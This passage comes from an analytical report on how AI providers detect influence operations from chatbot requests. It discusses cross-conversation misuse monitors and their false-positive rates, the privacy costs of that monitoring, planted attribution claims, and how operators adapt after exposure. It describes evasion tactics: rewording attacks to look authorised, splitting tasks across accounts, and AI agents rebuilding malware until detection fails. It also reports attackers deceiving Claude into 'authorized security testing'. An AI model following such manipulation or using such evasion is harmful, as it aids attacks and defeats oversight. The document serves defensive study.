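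Searching for the text online seems more independent because it uses evidence from outside the conversation. It would clear the game developer, since the lines written for the game's villagers never appear on X, but not an honest marketing agency, which also publishes what it drafts. For the agency, it is more useful to check whether the people who seem to have written the posts exist.

*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) describes a system designed to keep two kinds of evidence separate. It first measures whether the overall pattern of activity in a period differs from normal, without access to account names. Once that measurement is fixed, it looks for accounts whose activity repeatedly coincides with the distorted periods. An account that posts every day proves little by itself, and so does an unusual week, since a real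 scandal also makes thousands of people post at once.

This order keeps an investigator's suspicion of a particular account from influencing the judgement that something odd happened. But the two kinds of evidence are still not fully independent. For example, a football club's most loyal fans will also appear in every week that looks unusual because of a match.

### Research on detection across conversations

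Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test systems that combine evidence from many conversations. The studies cover hacking, weapons and attacks on companies' AI agents, so their error rates are only a rough guide to influence operations. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that many existing defences had trouble detecting harmful patterns of use, but defences that track a user's earlier requests showed promise.

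*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how much such a memory helps. Experts first divide each kind of attack into components. A phishing attack, for example, might need a page that captures passwords, a deceptive email and hosting instructions. A language model then marks which components the chatbot's answers contain in each conversation. The system adds up the marks for each user and flags anyone who has collected enough components of one attack.

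The researchers compared Magnet with other systems on 336 test scenarios. A detector that judged each conversation separately caught only 44.6 percent of the attacks, though 96.2 percent of its flags were correct. Magnet caught 75 percent of the attacks, and about 95 percent of its flags were correct, judging by its published scores.

The share of those flags that were correct is much higher than the 6 percent in the worked example, but only because the test contained so many attacks. If half of the scenarios were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6 percent of the harmless ones. At that rate it would flag about 43 million of 1.2 billion honest users.

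Magnet's design would also be hard to transfer to influence operations. It ignores what users say they intend, because they can easily lie, and assesses what they have obtained instead. That makes sense for a phishing kit, which is dangerous whatever its owner says about it. But a set of personas, a posting script and fifty comments could be for an influence operation, an advertising campaign or a novel, and often the only difference is what the user intends to do with them.

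Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, looked for users who split one task among several accounts. Their monitor works in three steps:

1. A standard monitor gives every request a score for suspicion.
2. The system groups the request with earlier ones that have a similar meaning, whichever accounts they came from.
3. When a group has gathered enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the worst of them together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

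Researchers tested a monitor by hiding hacking tasks in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81.1 to 87.2 percent of the attacks and wrongly blocked something in 2.35 to 3.09 percent of harmless conversations. At a hundred to one, it caught 65.8 percent of the attacks and wrongly interfered with 1.47 percent of harmless conversations. A standard monitor with the same false-positive rate caught 55 percent.

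Pooling the accounts therefore helped in both tests, but it helped less as harmless traffic grew, and real traffic would contain a far larger share of harmless conversations than the tests did. The team also had six people attack the monitor for two months and found that ambiguous requests stayed in its memory too long and caused many false positives, so the team changed how the monitor stores and ranks them.

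The rate of 1.47 percent is more than a thousand times the 1 in 100,000 assumed in the worked example, which shows that 1 in 100,000 is an ambitious target. The comparison is not entirely fair, because this monitor has to stop an attack in progress, while a provider looking for influence operations could wait for much stronger evidence.

Harmless activity that resembles an attack is harder to clear than ordinary use. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested detectors on 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios, half of which resembled attacks. One detector read every conversation in order, and another read only the 50 or so most suspicious fragments. Neither raised a false alarm on the 14 plainly harmless scenarios, but the first wrongly flagged seven of the 14 look-alikes and the second flagged three. When Azarafrooz had another model reword the attacks to seem like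 authorised work, the first detector caught 13 instead of 23, and the second caught 19 instead of 25.

The study is small, uses models from one company, and comes from a single author at a security firm. Zero errors in 14 cases also doesn't rule out rare mistakes. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless scenario in twenty would still get all 14 right about half the time. But the gap between plain cases and look-alikes, which include marketing agencies, is large.

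### Who is wrongly flagged

The 12,000 honest users in the worked example would not be a random sample of the public. They would mostly be people whose work resembles an influence operation:

- Agencies run many accounts and send clients reports full of reach figures.
- Campaign staff plan when to attack an opponent and draft messages for volunteers to post in their own names.
- Journalists paste in leaked documents to translate or summarise them.
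- Researchers build invented users to test what a platform recommends.
- Moderators upload lists of suspicious accounts and ask which ones belong together.
- Novelists need a believable monthly report from a troll farm.

Legitimate groups can look suspicious too. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), which is about attempts to copy an AI model by querying it, points out that ordinary users also coordinate. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a deadline, and a company's scripts send similar requests from several accounts. A monitor that searches for the most coordinated group will therefore always find one, even when every group is legitimate. On the day of a televised debate, it could well flag a campaign office.

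Journalists are the hardest case because their documents may be genuine. A reporter might obtain a Russian contractor's staff report and ask a chatbot to translate it. Because the report describes a real campaign, investigators would find the accounts and articles it lists. That would prove the report is authentic, but not that the user wrote it. A provider has to look at what the user does with the report. The contractor's employee may correct the figures and return next month with a new report, while the reporter is more likely to ask what the abbreviations mean.

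Scams pose a similar problem. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out. A filter that flagged every scam message would therefore flag many potential victims asking whether a message was real, as well as an OpenAI investigator who had pasted in one they received.

Agencies are difficult to judge for the opposite reason, since one that does legitimate work may also run influence operations. The Russian operation that OpenAI calls Stop News also wrote advertisements for what looked like ordinary companies and for unlicensed online gambling.

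A wrongly flagged user may lose access to a tool they need for work, perhaps during an election campaign. The companies' published threat reports list banned operations but don't show how many users investigators suspected and then cleared.

### Reading other people's work documents

False positives are a problem even if the provider never bans anyone, because a person or program has to read a staff report to decide whether it comes from an influence operation. In the worked example, investigators who opened every flagged account would read the documents of 15 honest users for each operator.

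Work documents also contain information about people who never agreed to the chatbot's terms. The user in Bangui uploaded assessments of radio staff and asked which employees to dismiss. If the station had been honest, Anthropic's investigators would have been reading the personnel records of reporters who might never have used Claude. A leaked file that a journalist uploads may identify its source. A provider may also end up reading a legitimate political party's confidential campaign plan.

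A provider can limit how many users' files people read by first comparing account data, request formats and public posts, then opening only the files of users who still look suspicious. The system in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* goes further by keeping account names out of its first stage.

Detection across conversations creates a different problem, because the provider has to keep records of what honest users did. Isak and Dressman's system stores a list of components for each user instead of the full text, which is less intrusive, but it never removes a component from the list. Brown and colleagues store suspicious requests from different accounts and show them to a language model together, so a user's harmless question may be used as evidence against another user.

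### Planted claims

People give chatbots false information about themselves for many reasons. Some want a text in the right official style, and others want to get past a refusal. Azarafrooz mentions a 2025 espionage campaign in which the attackers persuaded Claude that it was doing "authorized security testing". A more calculating user could name a false employer so that the provider would blame someone else.

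None of the sixteen cases includes a proven attempt to do this through a conversation. The network in Bangui came closest, with a ChatGPT invoice in the name of a French embassy employee. The operators may have meant to incriminate the employee or merely needed a name, but anyone who relied on the invoice alone would have suspected the wrong country.

A planted claim is more likely to mislead investigators about who is behind a campaign than about whether it exists. Someone who wants to blame a rival government can run a real campaign with fake accounts and say in the instructions to the chatbot that the work is for that government. Investigators will then find the accounts, and the match may make everything else in the instructions seem credible, including the false claim. They need separate evidence of who is behind the campaign, such as payments, account data or a document that only an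 insider could have.

A rival of the Emirates, for example, could have written the "Deadshot" file. Nothing published suggests that one did, and the deception would have required a great deal of work that served Emirati interests. That makes deception less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a state that already runs influence operations could do that much work.

Details that the work requires are harder to fake than statements about identity. The Sneer Review user could have left out the Propaganda Department and still received the same comments, so the claim took no effort to make. A planted claim works only if the provider's investigators see it, so a user who keeps naming an employer for no practical reason deserves some suspicion, although real operators do this too.

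### Why published cases give no detection rate

A detection rate is the number of operators a provider catches divided by the number who use its model. It can't be calculated from published cases, which include only some of the operators caught and don't show how many use the model. If every published operator had written a self-revealing request, that could mean either that all operators write them or that providers catch only those who do.

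The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI had reported over 40 networks by October 2025, including hackers, scammers and influence operations. Its findings on users linked to the Chinese state came from a selection of the accounts it had banned, and it called them a "limited snapshot". Companies are probably more likely to select operations with a performance review or a doctrine file, because they can explain them more fully and attribute them with more confidence. That would make self-revealing requests look more common than they are.

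Outside tips provide a little evidence about what a provider misses. Anthropic's investigations of two of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report began with such tips, so it had apparently not already found those two itself. The share of operations it misses cannot be calculated from these figures, because outsiders can only report operations they have found, and Anthropic has not published how many tips concerned accounts it had already banned.

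To test its detection, a provider could have staff pose as operators and write reports and scripts in the style of the known cases, then count how many of the test accounts its investigators find. This would measure only how well the provider catches imitations of operators it already knows about. It could also review a random sample of flagged users to estimate how many were honest.

Outsiders have much less evidence than Anthropic and OpenAI, because the companies usually do not publish the full prompts. Publishing them would let others judge the evidence, but it could also expose the people whom operators had profiled and show other operators which phrases had led to the campaign's detection. Giving a few outside researchers confidential access would avoid most of these risks, though everyone else would then have to trust the researchers as well as the company.

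Another provider can sometimes partly check a finding against its own records. After Anthropic described the influence-for-hire service in 2025, OpenAI linked it to the actor behind A2Z, an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI said Anthropic's detailed reporting made the connection possible. The link makes it less likely that Anthropic mistook a harmless customer for an influence operation, because OpenAI had separately concluded that the same actor was running one. It does not confirm Anthropic's account of what the service asked Claude to do.

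## Whether careful operators will stop

Operators can read OpenAI's and Anthropic's public threat reports. In June 2025 GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, reported that OpenAI had seen a Chinese team's performance review. A careful operator who heard this would have written the next review without a chatbot. If enough operators did the same, requests that reveal an operation would disappear from the providers' records even as the campaigns continued.

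### Reasons to expect fewer revealing requests

Operators have few other ways to find out what investigators notice. Hackers can test their malware against security software, which shows whether it has flagged each file. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents did this and kept rebuilding the malware until security products no longer recognised it. Providers give no such feedback on a staff report, so an operator may upload reports for months and then lose the account without learning which reports, if any, were the reason.

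Published cases fill only part of this gap, because the companies rarely say what first led them to an operation. An operator usually can't learn from these cases which request to avoid, but a cautious one can leave out anything the chatbot doesn't need.

Operators can often easily disguise the political purpose of their requests. The user in Bangui gave political scoring criteria neutral names partway through a conversation. Operators can also plan before they open the chatbot. Anthropic concluded from the Bangui user's recurring templates and instructions that the network had done most of its planning offline. In the Kenyan case, the user had settled the political messages before asking Claude to turn them into posts. The two users may not have been hiding their plans from Anthropic, since people often decide what they want before asking for help, but Anthropic still saw less of the planning.

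Anthropic lists increased operational security among the trends in its 2026 influence cases. Operators asked Claude to remove signs of machine writing, made new accounts look established before using them, and removed codenames from documents. They reached Claude through virtual private networks, foreign phone numbers, a series of accounts, and outside services that hid their network addresses.

Most of these precautions protect the operation from someone other than Anthropic, as when natural-sounding prose deceives readers or a well-prepared account deceives X or Facebook. The measures that do affect Anthropic hide where users are and which accounts belong together, but Anthropic can still read the requests. Some of the precautions were visible in those requests because operators wanted Claude's help with them. Anthropic's finding therefore shows that operators are taking more care, but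 not that they have begun to hide their purpose from the provider. The comparison with earlier years is also weak, since Anthropic's first threat report contained only one influence operation.

Some scammers have responded to a publicly known clue by removing long dashes from their text. They did so after months of online discussion about the dashes, and OpenAI concluded that they knew about that discussion. But removing a dash is easy, and the scammers who asked ChatGPT to do it revealed to OpenAI what they were trying to hide.

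### Several models

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that the people it banned increasingly seemed to use more than one company's models. For example, Chinese-language hackers who wrote phishing emails with ChatGPT also asked it what else they could automate with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm that they used DeepSeek this way.

IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* quotes Zohaib Ahmed, who runs the deepfake detection company Resemble.ai, as saying that bad actors hop "between models when they get banned". He concludes that restricting models is not enough and that detection tools are critical. His company sells such tools, but he is right that a ban by one provider doesn't stop an operator from using another. Operators may also switch models for other reasons, such as to make a better video.

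Dividing the work between companies would weaken the signal most if operators sent the revealing part, such as staff reports, to a company that never looks for influence operations. Published cases can't show how often this happens, because that company would have nothing to publish.

But moving work from one model to another can leave evidence with the first provider. The hackers who asked ChatGPT about DeepSeek revealed to OpenAI that they were considering a competitor's product. The Bangladeshi program's requests for image prompts suggested that another model would make the pictures. An operator can avoid such requests, but then has to prepare the material for the second model without the first one's help.

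### Stop News after its exposure

The Russian operation Stop News is a useful test of what operators do after exposure. OpenAI first reported on it in October 2024, and a year later OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described new accounts that seemed to be continuing the work, probably for a marketing company.

The most visible change was that the operators rarely asked for images in 2025, whereas in 2024 OpenAI had called the operation unusually prolific in its use of them. The French agency VIGINUM, which investigates foreign interference online, also found that the use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published their reports.

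The operators had turned to short news videos, which they typically prepared in three steps:

1. They pasted in a long Russian text and asked ChatGPT for a video script.
2. They asked for a French translation.
3. They asked for hashtags and a description that would help people find the video through search engines.

An AI-generated newsreader presented many of the videos. For the most elaborate ones, the operators split the Russian script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a video prompt for each, apparently for another company's model, which OpenAI could not identify.

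The operators still posed as the African and British news outlets that OpenAI had written about in 2024. They still praised Russia's role in Africa, criticised that of France and the United States, and attacked Ukraine. They also kept writing commercial advertisements and returned to ChatGPT.

VIGINUM's observation suggests that the operators gave up images because of the reports, but it shows only that they did so afterwards. They may simply have wanted more viewers. In August 2025 the main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four reposts. A YouTube channel with the newsreader had about 255,000 views across 50 videos. OpenAI found no sign that people were sharing the videos, but a marketing company could still prefer them for the view count.

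Caution does not easily explain why the operators kept the outlets' names, since the names helped OpenAI connect the new accounts to the old operation. The operators had only 172 followers on X, so they would have lost little of their audience there by changing the names. Perhaps a client had paid for those particular outlets, or the websites were too much trouble to replace.

A grammatical mistake may help explain why the operators returned to ChatGPT. One video caption used "ces" where the correct French word was "ses", although ChatGPT's translation had it right. OpenAI inferred that the caption was transcribed from the audio and that nobody with good French had checked it. A Russian team that publishes in French without a French speaker needs a translator for every video. Another model could have translated them, but the operators already knew how to use ChatGPT.

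The Stop News case shows that operators may return to a provider that has exposed them. But OpenAI's 2025 account of the case mentions no staff reports, so it doesn't show whether operators would still trust that provider with their paperwork.

### Models on the operator's own machines

An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own computers has no provider. Open-weight models used to be poor substitutes for the best closed models, which are available only through a company's service, but the gap is now small. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated that the leading open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

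The gap varies with the task. It was six to seven months for hacking and related skills in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An operator who wants a monthly report has much simpler needs. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's general index. OpenAI's o3, released two months before the company exposed Sneer Review, scores 147.3. Each score has a margin of error of several points, but a freely downloadable model now appears at least as capable as those available to Sneer Review's staff.

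Operators therefore no longer have a good reason to stay with a provider for its models' capability, but they may stay for convenience. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and someone to maintain it, whereas the network in Bangui paid a little over €20 a month for each chatbot. An operator can also rent access to an open-weight model, and Epoch tested several this way through hosting companies such as Together and Fireworks. The model's developer then can't see the requests, but they still pass through another company's servers. It is unclear whether such companies look for influence operations as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

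Chinese chatbots are an especially easy alternative for operators in China, because the chatbots' owners have little reason to expose a campaign that serves the Chinese government. But the Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs operators used ChatGPT, even though they were writing about American AI. A comment quoted in FOX 5 New York's *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* calls this "ironic". The Tech and Tariffs operators hid their location to use a service that could expose them and, according to OpenAI, had it edit their work reports.

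### Why staff may keep asking

Influence operators have to produce paperwork whether or not they use a chatbot. OpenAI found that they were mostly fitting AI into the way they already worked. However many threat reports OpenAI publishes, officials will still want to know what a team did last month, and contractors will still have to show clients results before sending the next invoice.

Exposure can even give operators more to write. After WhatsApp banned groups belonging to a scam centre, probably in Cambodia, the scammers generated messages blaming a competitor for false complaints. Those messages were for the scammers' targets, but an influence operator who has lost forty accounts may have to give a superior a similar explanation.

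In KJZZ's October 2026 coverage of the Dark Clark case, Darren Linvill explained the Russian reports by saying that "underlings" wanted to "do less work in the same way that a lot of us use AI". He saw AI as more than a way to save work for the Iranian operators of Bogus Bylines, because it made their articles sound authentic enough for real outlets to publish. If he is right, the Russian staff could have given up ChatGPT and done the tedious work themselves, but the Iranians would have lost much of what made their campaign effective.

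Operators may keep using chatbots to avoid tedious work, even when their managers forbid it. Suppose an employee saves two hours by ignoring a ban on writing reports with a chatbot. If the provider notices, the campaign may lose its accounts and the client may end up in the news, but the employee probably won't be named. The employee gets all of the benefit and only a small share of the harm. The manager can't easily enforce the ban by reading the reports, because one written with ChatGPT may look much like one written without it.

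Senior staff also disclose too much. The user in Bangui was deciding which reporters to dismiss, and Anthropic traced the Bina account to a director-level official. Two Chinese surveillance cases in Anthropic's 2026 report are more striking. In one, a user said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state, a job that should have made them more careful if the claim is true. In the other, a state security bureau had Claude write an internal manual on using AI for surveillance. An office could use such a manual to tell its staff to be careful with chatbots, but the bureau put this one on an American company's servers by having Claude write it.

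Operators who learn to be careful also don't necessarily pass that caution on to people who enter the business later. Anthropic found one operator building a course to teach others how to do this work with AI. Such a course could teach caution too, but a beginner with a new client may still care more about starting the campaign than about a two-year-old threat report.

The best argument that careful operators will stop using services like ChatGPT is that people who want less work will use whichever tool is nearest. If an agency puts a good open-weight model on its office computers, the easiest tool for its staff will also be the safe one, and they won't need a rule telling them to use it. Large state institutions could do this most easily. It may not work immediately, since the Chinese user who reported on local tests of open-weight models still edited those reports with ChatGPT. Small marketing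 companies and lone operators are less likely to make the effort, so any decline would probably start with governments.

### What each request costs to give up

Some kinds of operational request would be harder for operators to give up than others. The following example is a fictional team with 100 personas, each of which sees 30 posts a day. All the figures are assumptions about how long a person would need to do the work without AI.

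| Work | Amount | Time for each | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff report | 1 a month | 3 hours | 3 |
| Repairs to posting scripts | 2 a month | 10 hours | 20 |
| Decisions to like, comment on or ignore a post | 3,000 a day | 10 seconds | 250 |

The team could write its own report in a morning. Repairing its scripts takes longer, and a team without a programmer can't do it at all. It would have to hire one, and then another person would know about the campaign. But once a script works, the team needs no further help with it until something breaks.

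The decisions about accounts would take more than one full-time employee, not counting the time to write replies. Without AI, the team would have to run fewer personas or let them ignore most of what they see. Either change would shrink the campaign, while giving up AI help with the report would not affect the posts.

This ranking measures how much operators would lose by doing without AI, which is different from how hard it would be to switch to another model. Three thousand short decisions a day are well suited to a model on the team's own computers, because each is simple and there are enough of them to justify the cost of the hardware. A single monthly report does not justify buying anything. A careful operator might therefore move the decisions first and keep writing the reports in an ordinary chatbot, because it is already open on somebody's screen.

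How much operators need a request is a poor guide to how long it will last as a signal. They could stop sending chatbot providers the requests they need most and keep sending the ones they could most easily do without.

### What publication gives away

Both companies say they publish to help others. Anthropic believes it has a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services. It hopes that other developers will recognise similar patterns and that governments and civil society will see threats more clearly as they emerge. OpenAI gives a similar reason in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), and includes the public among those it wants to help better identify foreign manipulation.

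OpenAI's experience with scam centres supports part of this argument. The centres often start again after a ban with some of their habits changed. A company that knows only its own cases may not recognise them when they return, so OpenAI thinks it is important to share what it learns across the industry. OpenAI and Meta have each passed on information that helped with further investigations.

The companies could do much of this privately. OpenAI can send Meta a list of accounts without publishing a report, and operators can't learn from a list they never see. But private sharing reaches only the people the provider thinks to contact. When NPR asked the Middle East Monitor about the invented journalists it had published, the site said it was reviewing how it handles submissions and strengthening its editorial checks. Other small outlets that accept articles from strangers can learn from the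 same case if it is made public, and no provider would know to contact them all.

A public warning doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Posts by one of the invented journalists were still on Daily Kos when NPR published its story. Publishing a warning also lets outsiders correct the provider, as VIGINUM and other researchers did when they showed that Stop News had no real partnerships with British websites.

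How much operators learn from a published report depends on how specific it is. OpenAI's statement that it had read a performance review showed them that a provider can see such documents, and later cases show the same thing to anyone who missed it. Describing the exact phrase or habit that led to an account would be more harmful, because operators could avoid it immediately without changing anything else. OpenAI and Anthropic seldom publish that information.

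In October 2026 X published much less. According to VOA's *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to China, Russia and Iran*, the company announced the suspensions before the American midterm elections without giving evidence or saying how many accounts it linked to each country. Operators, like everyone else, can learn almost nothing from such a statement. As VOA describes it, the announcement contained nothing like the hashtag that Linvill had searched for after X's disclosure in August.

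Companies currently describe an operator's documents but withhold the lead, which seems a reasonable compromise. This gives up some deterrence, but secrecy would not provide that deterrence either, since an operator who has never heard of a ban has no reason to fear one. The most obvious lesson, that providers read some of these conversations, has been public since 2024, and the companies can't make it secret again by publishing less.

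### How to read the trend

If providers publish fewer cases in 2027, that won't show that fewer people are running influence operations. The number of published cases depends on how many operations exist, what share of them use the provider's model, what share of those the provider catches, and what share of those it describes in public. Suppose there are 100 operations, half use the model, the provider catches 40 percent of them, and it publishes half of what it catches:

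100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10 published cases

If any one of the four numbers halves, the published total is five, but other evidence might help to tell the causes apart.

| Cause of the decline | What changes | What else might be visible |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fewer operations exist | Platforms also find fewer new networks |
| Departure | Fewer operators use the provider's model | Platforms find as many networks, but their text matches nothing the model wrote |
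| Concealment | The provider catches a smaller share | Platforms find as many networks, and some of their text leads to accounts the provider had missed |
| Less reporting | The provider publishes a smaller share | The provider bans as many operations as before but describes fewer |

These causes can occur together. If the most careful operators leave for open-weight models, for instance, the ones who remain will be less careful on average. Providers might then see a larger share of self-revealing requests and wrongly conclude that individual operators were getting sloppier.

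An increase would be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic described one influence operation in its first threat report and nine in September 2026. More people were using AI by then, and Anthropic may also have had more investigators or better detection.

The cases published so far show no decline in paperwork that reveals an operation. In the Dark Clark case, which OpenAI published on 8 October 2026, sixteen months after the news about Sneer Review, the operators used ChatGPT mainly for reports to their superiors. But this is one operation, and OpenAI may have caught it because of those reports.

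A better measure would be the share of operations that made self-revealing requests, leaving out every operation that a provider found through an operational request. If that share fell from year to year, operators who still used the model would probably be getting more careful. Of the published cases, only Sneer Review and the network in Bangui clearly qualify for the count, and both had given a chatbot revealing staff paperwork. The Kenyan campaign, which had not, might be a third, depending on what first led OpenAI to it. Two or three cases are far too few to show a trend, but OpenAI and Anthropic could calculate the share from their own records and publish it each year without revealing any prompts.
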